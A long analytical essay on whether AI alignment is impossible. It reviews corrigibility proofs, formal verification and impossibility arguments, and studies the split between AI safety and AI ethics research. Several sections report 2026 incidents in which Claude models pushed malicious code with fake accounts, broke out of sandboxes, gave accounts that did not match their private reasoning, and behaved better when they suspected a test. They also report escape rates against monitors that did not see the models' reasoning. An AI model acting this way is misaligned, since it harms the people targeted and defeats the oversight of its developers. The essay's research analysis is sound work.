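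Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the hospital's system is considering an order. Waiting scores +1 and acting at once scores −1. With a weight of 7, acting at once therefore loses 14 points. Disabling the switch can't improve the system's score for keeping the switch working. If the job score also runs from −1 to +1, the system could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible changes and 2 for the job, a total of 13. So the system does better by waiting, however good the order looks. Nayebi proves that this holds whenever the weights are far enough apart, and extends the guarantee to systems that act repeatedly and create other systems.

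The proof is less surprising than it may sound, since Nayebi gives the system its largest reward for waiting. Training a system that actually has these goals is harder. Nayebi allows for errors in training. With the weights above, the chance of a violation in one round is at most 7/3 times a combined measure of the errors in the system's planning and its learned scores. But that measure includes the largest error across all possible situations, which no finite set of tests can establish. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, which Arvan and Santos-Grueiro consider the main problem.

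Nayebi also proves that a system can accept correction without doing good, or the reverse. The guarantee that people benefit overall assumes a supervisor who switches the system off whenever that would be better. A tired pharmacist who approves everything would not meet this condition. A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, pointed out that none of the five scores explicitly forbids killing everyone, even though correction requires living people. Nayebi replied that the score for avoiding irreversible changes could cover this.

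### Using limits to choose a method

Nayebi's design follows from earlier work on what alignment requires. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a conversation in which *N* people and AI systems exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates for each of *M* objectives differ by at most ε. Each objective gives a score to every one of the *D* states that a task might be in.

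Even if everyone involved is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power, the worst case requires at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. This formula alone does not establish Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. For one person, one AI system, a million values and an error of 1%, it gives about 27 million bits, ignoring a constant factor, which is roughly the size of a photograph on a phone.

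The work needed to reach agreement becomes hopelessly large if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. A hospital with 100 drugs, each in or out of stock, has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. But human values may not require that many objectives, since "keep insulin in stock" covers half of those states. A more serious result is that, under some further assumptions about the messages, the work also grows in proportion to *D*. It can grow exponentially with *D* for agents with limited computing power if they have to agree about rare events.

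One of Nayebi's examples is much less worrying than it looks. It gives an upper limit on how many steps one procedure might take, and that limit is a number about 26 billion digits long. Alignment itself might need far fewer steps. The task in the example has only one possible state, so two agents who can both evaluate the objective have nothing to disagree about.

A reader of the summary objected that language models already learn from about 10^15 bits of text, so a developer might only have to point a model to the values it has already learned. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies no matter when the model gets the information. The reader replied that some bits are much easier to get than others, which seems right, since developers train models on that text anyway.

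Nayebi's practical advice doesn't depend on the most dramatic figures. Developers should choose a small set of values for each use, with corrigibility as the default, and concentrate testing on the most dangerous situations. They should also keep obedience from competing with performance. Nayebi proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility across environments in which shutdown earns nothing, catastrophes earn something, and the system can rewrite its rewards to be much larger. (Nayebi's own five scores add up to a single number, so the lesson is about what a reward contains and how its parts are weighted.)

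Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary hacked system will ever become unsafe. An algorithm can, however, efficiently check whether the system becomes unsafe within a limited number of steps, so Nayebi recommends repeated short audits.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove that particular AI systems are safe. Their co-author Nora Ammann describes the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI's output took effect, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the output against the specification before it takes effect. For example, a hospital that uses an AI to order insulin might require that the chance of any ward running out this week be at most 1%. The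 verifier would block any order that did not provably meet this limit under the world model's assumptions about patients and deliveries.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out failures caused by certain bugs but couldn't guarantee that the lander would arrive safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

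Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are even harder to model. Some supporters of formal proof hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

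A reader accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, because supporters had also proposed the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This goal wouldn't require a simulated body, but meeting it wouldn't stop anyone from making a dangerous virus that wasn't one of those pathogens.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. If the hospital's model gives a range of one to nine days for insulin deliveries, it can be right without predicting the exact day any lorry will arrive. The system can also keep checking whether the model still fits. If a delivery hasn't come by the tenth day, the model is wrong, and the system can hand control to a more cautious backup, such as the pharmacist.

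One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to think that such models could be both reliable and informative, and added that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. The second complaint is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring checks the model. The first is harder to answer. If the hospital made its model safer by allowing for deliveries that take up to a year, it could prove that its wards would not run out only by keeping an impractically large stock of insulin. Somebody can probably find a range of delivery times that is both safe and useful, but nobody knows how to find such a range for the effects of a persuasive chatbot on a billion people.

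### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, even proofs about software took too much work for most uses. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is around 165,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes how he mostly gave up formal verification for random testing because verification was so hard to scale. He thinks the AI models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. With their help, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. Lean checks every step, so a wrong proof from the AI only wastes time.

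This helps with the part of the problem Dickson worried about least. He expected AI to get better at proving things, but doubted it would help much with modelling the world or stating what people want until it was too late. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. He also doubts that AI will fundamentally change what automatic verification can do, since a clever model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller".

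*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often don't mean what they should. If the pharmacist asks that wards never run out of insulin, the translation might require only that *recorded* stock never reach zero. A system could meet that requirement by failing to record what the wards use, and still pass the checker. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most unsafe actions one by one did not reliably get an agent to finish its task safely.

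Donaldson is now working on Keystone, a project to verify the software that runs large language models. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's parameters define exactly what the software should compute. Success would protect users from crashes and data leaks, but it would not make the model honest, since verified software would run a deceptive model just as correctly.

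The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Keystone, also runs Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple started to put guaranteed-safe methods into practice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

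The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who now directs it, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also says that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Proofs have become easier to produce, which has made verified software much more practical, but this has not shown that anyone can verify a general AI system's effects on the world.

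### Getting AI to do the research

Many alignment researchers hope that AI will help solve the problem. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. People could therefore use AI-produced research they would have struggled to do themselves, as long as they could recognise when it was good.

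Leike later moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he argues that people do not have to align a superintelligence directly. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People could still read and understand this model's work, he adds, and if they could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model.

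That last step assumes that the problem has a solution, so it is no evidence against the view that it has none. If Landry and Ellen are right, the most an automated researcher could do is confirm that there is no solution. The argument does show that people might not have to find the solution themselves.

Leike reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing almost all of his team's research code. But he says the team had made little progress on difficult tasks with no clear way to grade the answers, and that alignment research is one of these. He thinks researchers can get round this by measuring progress on the parts they can grade and having models replicate the most interesting results many times.

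A reader of the essay doubted that replication would be enough. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model may share a blind spot that could affect hundreds of small judgements, such as what to plot or which result looks odd enough to report. If so, a thousand copies could agree on a wrong answer. Automated alignment research that people can trust is still unproven, although automated coding already exists.

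### Whether the laboratories expect to succeed

Leike says he has never been more optimistic about alignment. Early in 2025, models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying, which made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. By the end of the year, he thought fairly simple changes to training had greatly improved the models. His best evidence comes from audits in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, a measure he calls "very imperfect".

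Yet he describes all this as alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still understand what the models write. Once models regularly do things that people can't follow, he expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way. He calls aligning such models an unsolved problem.

His colleague Evan Hubinger gives a similar account under a gloomier title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want. The two researchers broadly agree about present models, and neither claims to know how to align much more capable ones.

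Others emphasise how much depends on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who calls the existential risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. The 7% is a personal judgement, but anyone who shares it must think alignment is possible. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* likewise begins with the thesis that AI safety "will not be solved on its own".

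In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a "pessimistic scenario" in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. It said its job in that case would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe, and to warn the world against building dangerous systems. Yampolskiy thinks the case for that warning is already strong, but Anthropic has continued to build more capable models.

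## Where the positions part, and what evidence bears on each point

Hubinger finds most current language models fairly well aligned, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both could be right, because they judge different systems by different standards. Many disagreements about whether alignment is impossible look like this when you compare the arguments.

| Argument | What cannot be done | For which systems | To what standard | Over what period | Kind of reasoning |
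|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Tell safe programs from harmful ones | All programs, and a superintelligence able to run any of them | Always right | Any | Deduction |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | Fully predict and control an AI | Any AI with general intelligence | Guaranteed | Any | Deduction |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Certify that a system stays safe | AGI that rewrites itself | Sound, complete and fast | After every update | Deduction, intractability |
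| Agarwal | Certify that a system is aligned | Large neural networks | Sound, complete and fast | At the time of the check | Intractability, induction |
| Arvan | Know that a model is aligned | Large language models | Reliable evidence | All future conditions | Induction |
| Santos-Grueiro | Tell an aligned system from one that complies only under test | Systems that can recognise a test | From test behaviour alone | From testing into use | Indistinguishability |
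| Yampolskiy | Keep control | Self-improving superintelligence | No risk of extinction | For ever | Several kinds, and analogy |
| Landry and Ellen | Keep the world fit for people | Machinery that maintains itself | Human survival | Up to about 500 years | Evolutionary argument |
| Spizzirri | Stay aligned with fixed values | Capable, autonomous systems | Robustly | As the world changes | Philosophical argument |
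| Armstrong and Mindermann | Learn what people want from what they do | Any learner with no assumptions about people | Even with complete data | Any | Indistinguishability |
| Mishra | Combine everyone's preferences | Chatbots trained on human feedback | All of Arrow's conditions | Each decision | Trade-offs |
| Eckersley | Rank populations acceptably | Anything with a consistent ranking | Every strong moral judgement at once | Any | Trade-offs |
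| LaCroix | Align a system completely | Complex systems that affect many people | In every respect, with everyone who matters | Any | Conceptual argument |

The last column uses the five categories from Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey wherever one fits. They trace most impossibility results to a mismatch in size, in which something small has to stand in for something larger. Deduction fails when a set of rules has to settle more questions than it can prove answers to, as with the halting problem. Induction fails when limited experience has to pick out one hypothesis from an unlimited number, as with Goodman's emeralds. More experience can help with induction but not with indistinguishability, where different causes produce exactly the same data. Trade-offs arise when no option is best in every respect, and intractability arises when an answer exists but takes too much time or memory to compute.

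The survey lists 44 results. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark eight of them as unproved in at least one version, and another five as having proofs that are not rigorous. Those five include three results of their own and Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable, which they describe as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't fit the survey's categories, because it is a forecast of what selection will do to a population of machines. Observations could support or undermine that forecast, but a theorem could establish it only if combined with many facts about hardware. LaCroix's argument doesn't fit either, because it is about whether complete alignment is a coherent goal. Spizzirri's argument is close to the conjecture that no written code of morality could match people's moral intuitions in all circumstances. The survey lists that conjecture under induction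 and marks it as unproved.

The survey also sorts results by whether they concern formal models or systems that learn from data, but not by the standard they set or the period they cover, which are what the two sides disagree about most. Most of the arguments with proofs rule out perfection or show that one source of evidence isn't enough on its own. Some arguments go further and claim that even a more modest goal, such as human survival alongside self-sufficient machines, is impossible, but most of these have no proof.

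### Every possible system, or the one somebody builds

Nobody has proved that no useful AI belongs to any class of programs people can check, which would settle this point in the critics' favour, or produced a highly capable system with a proven safety property that matters, which would settle it against them. The evidence from 2026 instead shows how much investigators can learn about a particular model without a proof, and how much they can miss.

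In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a hacking test. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

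In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

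The investigators found specific faults that somebody can try to correct. They did this without a universal checker, using one model that they could run repeatedly under slightly different conditions. Rice's theorem did not predict these faults or prevent anyone from finding them. But finding faults is easier than showing that none remain, and the findings do not weaken what Arvan and Santos-Grueiro argue about the second task.

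In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy consider someone who reads a machine's explanation of a decision before choosing whether to accept it. Unless the explanation is the full record of the computation, several different explanations will fit the decision, and the reader cannot tell which is true. A machine that gains from deceiving the reader can therefore choose harmful decisions that have innocent explanations, and it gains more the better it can predict the reader. They only sketch a proof, but the danger is realistic. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, in cases where the history already contained reasoning about sabotage. When it continued the sabotage, its private reasoning and its outward account disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models.

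Reading the reasoning may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Being able to examine one actual system, rather than having to check every possible one, is an advantage, but a smaller one if the system can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

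### Certainty or tolerable risk

Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out any 100% guarantee of safety, partly because deduction has limits and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. They also say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, a large concession for a survey of impossibility results. They ask how strong a guarantee is enough, and compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake dominates the decision however small its probability.

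To settle this point, people would have to agree on a tolerable level of risk and then measure a system's risk well enough to know whether it falls within that level. Experiments can't get people to agree on what is tolerable. A hospital that already accepts a few wrong orders in 10,000 might accept the same rate from software, but few people would accept the same odds of human extinction.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If that is how the model behaves in use, Anthropic reduced a serious fault by more than nine-tenths within a few months, which is hard to reconcile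 with the idea that alignment efforts are futile.

However, 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. (Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for Mythos Preview, from different tests run by Anthropic.) A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so the 3.1% might describe only how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it is suspicious.

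A rough calculation shows how much the model's suspicion of being tested could matter. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, but suppose the model was just as suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox. If suspicion made no difference, its breach rate in similar situations outside a test would also be 3.1%. If suspicion always stopped it from reaching outside the sandbox, then every breach came from the 4% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and its breach rate in those was about 78%. Both extremes fit the published figures. The true rate could also be below 3.1%, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more reckless in a test than in use. Mythos 5 used roughly this reasoning to excuse its own actions. Considering the possibility of a test is also very different from believing in it.

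To narrow this range, researchers can change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%.

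This is direct evidence that signs of a test can improve the newer model's behaviour. But it comes from a single setting, chosen because earlier work suggested it would be the most revealing, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the same ratio applied to the sandbox tests, the 3.1% would correspond to about 15% without the signs, still well below Mythos 5's 39%. The ratio for cheating may not carry over to sandboxes, but the calculation shows that a model can behave better partly because it sees signs of a test and still have improved.

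Anthropic is better placed to run such experiments than an outsider with only a few days. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives the frequency of awareness but little about its effect. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators with access to the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice to the model's treating the situation as a test, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The report doesn't say whether those choices were usually better or worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models did better in replays of the July incident because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

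The sandbox rate also measures what a model is inclined to do, not what it could do. In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A developer who relies on the model's good inclinations therefore has weaker protection if those inclinations fail.

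Looking at what models have already done avoids some of these problems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after finding four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, one of which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These figures don't give a failure rate, because a model can break into a real system only if it has a connection to one. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so the search depended partly on the kind of system under investigation.

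Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the later models but says such ratings come down to "vibes". Nobody can compare "low" with the one in a billion that Yao expects society to demand. The critics are right that developers can't offer certainty, but it is more damaging for now that developers can't state the risk as a number that outsiders have reason to trust.

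### Safe at release or safe indefinitely

Landry and Ellen could grant every favourable test result and still expect alignment to fail later, because their concern is whether corrections keep up with new errors for as long as the machinery exists. A few good years could not prove that they will, but a growing backlog of unnoticed or unfixable errors would be evidence that they won't.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, so correction is possible from one model to the next. Detection was slower. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January, but the company didn't identify it until August. A seven-month delay is a problem if the next model arrives before anyone has understood what the last one did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct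 requires long reasoning, but according to 凤凰网 it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release can't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing systems in stages, collecting live data on what they do, handling incidents and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. These measures answer the ordinary version of the problem, in which a system or its surroundings change and people notice too late. But requiring renewal only works if somebody can refuse it, and Landry and Ellen describe a world in which nobody has that power.

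No machinery of that kind exists, so the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about it. People still trained the models, owned the computers and decided what to release next. In a more informative experiment, researchers would let a closed population of software agents maintain and modify itself for many generations. They would assign some agents to preserve a particular rule and measure whether violations accumulated. The experiment would leave out mines and chip factories, but it would provide data on some points now argued by analogy.

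Brcic and Yampolskiy complicate the suggestion that an aligned AI could keep itself honest by running many copies. They argue that if a self-interested system is copied by accident, neither copy can perfectly control the other, because each wants the same scarce resources for itself. They allow that copies could stay aligned if each one also valued the others, provided they could recognise one another and keep out impostors. The copies in that scheme would therefore need to share an aim outside themselves, such as keeping patients alive.

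### A fixed target or a continuing dispute

The incidents of 2026 have little to do with disputed values. Nobody involved argued that Mythos 5 was right to deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code, and the model's own output often described such an attack as harmful. The failures therefore can't show that human values are impossible to capture, but they do show that developers failed to meet standards everyone agreed on, which is a problem for the view that philosophical disputes are the main obstacle.

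Evidence on this point would have to come from cases where people disagree. A hospital could publish the rationing rule its software follows, let patients challenge it, and revise it every year. If the software followed each new rule and the losing side kept a fair chance of changing the next one, that would support Gabriel's view that a fair procedure can stand in for agreement. If the software gradually shaped what patients asked for, so that they stopped challenging the rule, Spizzirri's worry about consent would look justified. Such a trial would take years, and its results would depend on the hospital as much as on the software.

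Some of the dispute would remain whatever the trial's results. People who think "aligned with human values" requires only a legitimate decision about who gets the cancer drug may be satisfied with a popular procedure, but those who think it requires the right answer will not accept that as a substitute.

Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that people could change their own values as well as the machine's. They imagine the two evolving together under some higher principles, perhaps with AI leading the process, and people being taught an ethics that is more consistent and easier to write down. This would make alignment easier by changing the values the machine has to match. People do revise their values, sometimes for the better, but a critic such as Spizzirri would want to know who chose the higher principles. The survey also mentions Yampolskiy's idea of giving each person a separate simulated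 world, which would avoid combining preferences but wouldn't help the ten patients, who need the drug in the real world.

### Arguments that would also rule out trusting people

Hospitals trust pharmacists, within limits and mostly with good results. If an argument that nobody can align an AI system would work equally well against trusting pharmacists, then either it has a false premise or its conclusion is compatible with that kind of trust.

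Most of the arguments in the table also apply to people. The Cambridge researchers made this point about undecidability in their reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' unprovable truths are unprovable for a pharmacist too. Her good record is finite, as Arvan, Agarwal and Yao would point out, and it fits both an honest pharmacist and one waiting for a theft worth the risk. Staff behave better during inspections, which is the problem Santos-Grueiro describes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is already about people, Arrow's is about electorates, and Eckersley's applies to any consistent moral view. Spizzirri's argument also applies to professional codes and national constitutions, whose wording stays the same while the world they were written for changes. LaCroix would presumably agree that no employee is completely aligned either.

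Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability does especially badly on this test. His own survey distinguishes four kinds of control. A system under explicit control takes orders literally, one under implicit control applies common sense to them, one under aligned control works out what the person meant, and one under delegated control decides for itself what is best for the person. The proof rules out only perfect *explicit* control, because it relies on self-defeating orders such as "Disobey me", which a system can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over herself, but people still keep most of their resolutions.

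Landry and Ellen's argument holds up better. Institutions do drift from their founders' ideals, and companies that put survival ahead of those ideals often outlast those that don't. But companies still depend on living people, unlike the machinery in the argument, so pointing to human institutions is not enough to dismiss the argument. Its main weakness is that its central step lacks support.

An argument that fails the test can still have value, because trust in people has limits too. The pharmacist works at human speed, can't be in every hospital at once, and will eventually retire. Nobody would give her permanent, irreversible power over everyone's survival just because she had a clean record. If a developer proposes to give an AI system that much power, Arvan's argument is a good reason to refuse, and an equally good reason to refuse a human candidate. The arguments from underdetermination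 are therefore much stronger against building an all-powerful system than against using AI in general.

### Different policies from similar premises

The critics disagree about what to do. Stop AI, a protest group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Yampolskiy wants developers to build narrow tools and not general superintelligence. Either position follows from an impossibility claim only if the impossible thing is something people can't safely do without. Certainty doesn't meet that condition, since people do without it in medicine and aviation. Showing that any superintelligence will probably kill everyone would justify a ban even if alignment were possible in principle, as Yudkowsky thinks it is. In their survey, Yampolskiy and Brcic recommend the milder measures of keeping systems receptive to information from people and preserving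 an option for people to undo what has been done.

Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the claim that perfect alignment is impossible. They want many AI systems with different goals and values, none of them dominant, so that the others can counterbalance any one that becomes harmful. According to King's College London, they see a drawback in commercial models' resistance to provocation, because it also makes a model hard to correct if it goes wrong.

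Their own proof is a problem for this plan, because if no finite set of controls can make one AI predictable, adding more AIs to control it won't make the group predictable either. The researchers could answer that the group needs only to be resilient, but then a single system might also be safe enough without being predictable. The plan also depends on rival AIs having different faults. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of Mythos 5 in models from several providers, so the rivals might fail in the same way at the same time. The plan would also have machines compete, and Landry and Ellen expect such competition to select for machines that have no use for people.

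Melo and colleagues think developers can avoid undecidability by building only from components with proven properties. This is more hopeful than a ban, but for powerful systems the two have much in common. If unrestricted designs are cheaper or more capable, some developers will prefer them, and somebody will have to forbid them. The two sides then disagree about how much useful AI would be left. Supporters of a ban could accept a hospital system built to Melo and colleagues' specification without giving up anything they care about.

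LaCroix treats alignment as a problem of governance, in which institutions keep deciding who a system should serve, how much misalignment is acceptable and who bears the consequences. This policy rests on the weakest premise, that complete alignment can't be achieved. It suits systems whose mistakes people can notice and reverse, but is much less suited to a system that could disempower its overseers, because they might not get to make the next decision. A regulator would also have to judge whether a model like Mythos 5.2 is aligned enough, which requires knowing how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

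## How far apart the research communities are

Most researchers who study the dangers of AI work in either AI safety or AI ethics. AI safety grew out of worries about losing control of advanced systems and includes most of the alignment community. AI ethics deals with issues such as bias, privacy and accountability, and draws on science and technology studies (STS). Several studies have measured how rarely researchers in the two fields work together or discuss each other's ideas. None was designed to measure the dispute over whether alignment is impossible, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

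### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent". When tested on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. So they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

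Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. A paper on formal verification for AI in healthcare, for example, would match one keyword on each list and score 0.5. By this measure, 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed. An author's score is the same share, calculated across all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together. They found that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same group, and concluded that over four in five collaborations are between people who both work only on safety or both work only on ethics.

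This can't be quite right, because 51% of these authors are mixed. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have written any of these papers together, since a joint paper would count towards both their scores. Any link between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side. (Their percentages for the separate fields imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them. That puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, within a field, with no links left over for a third group.) It is safer to say that about five in six links join people who lean the same way.

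That is still a strong tendency, since only about half the links would stay within a group if authors chose partners regardless of field. But the method produces some of it, because the links and the labels come from the same papers. When five people write a paper on reward hacking, it creates ten links among them and also moves all five of their scores towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised ones, but shuffling the labels or the links removes this dependence between them, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the method.

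### How much depends on a few people

The study's abstract reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The 85% is the share of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers that pass through the best-connected authors.

| Chains between the fields that pass through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
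|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing the top 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

In the networks where the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, the best-connected 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific collaborators would link almost any two groups of authors in this network, so the concentration has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also argue that removing the top authors makes the bridges collapse much faster than in the randomised networks, but the last row of the table doesn't support this.

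Their evidence on distance is better, though the effect is modest. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. But ethics researchers are also poorly connected to each other. Such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than the share for safety-ethics pairs.

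### Which papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship doesn't measure whether researchers answer each other's arguments. The Cambridge researchers replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks, for example, but that reply created no co-authorship link. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring debate because they examined the texts. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and, separately, on how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

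| Category | Engagement | Combination | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low scores can't show that anyone refused, because someone writing about how image classifiers cope with noise, for example, has no particular reason to discuss labour rights.

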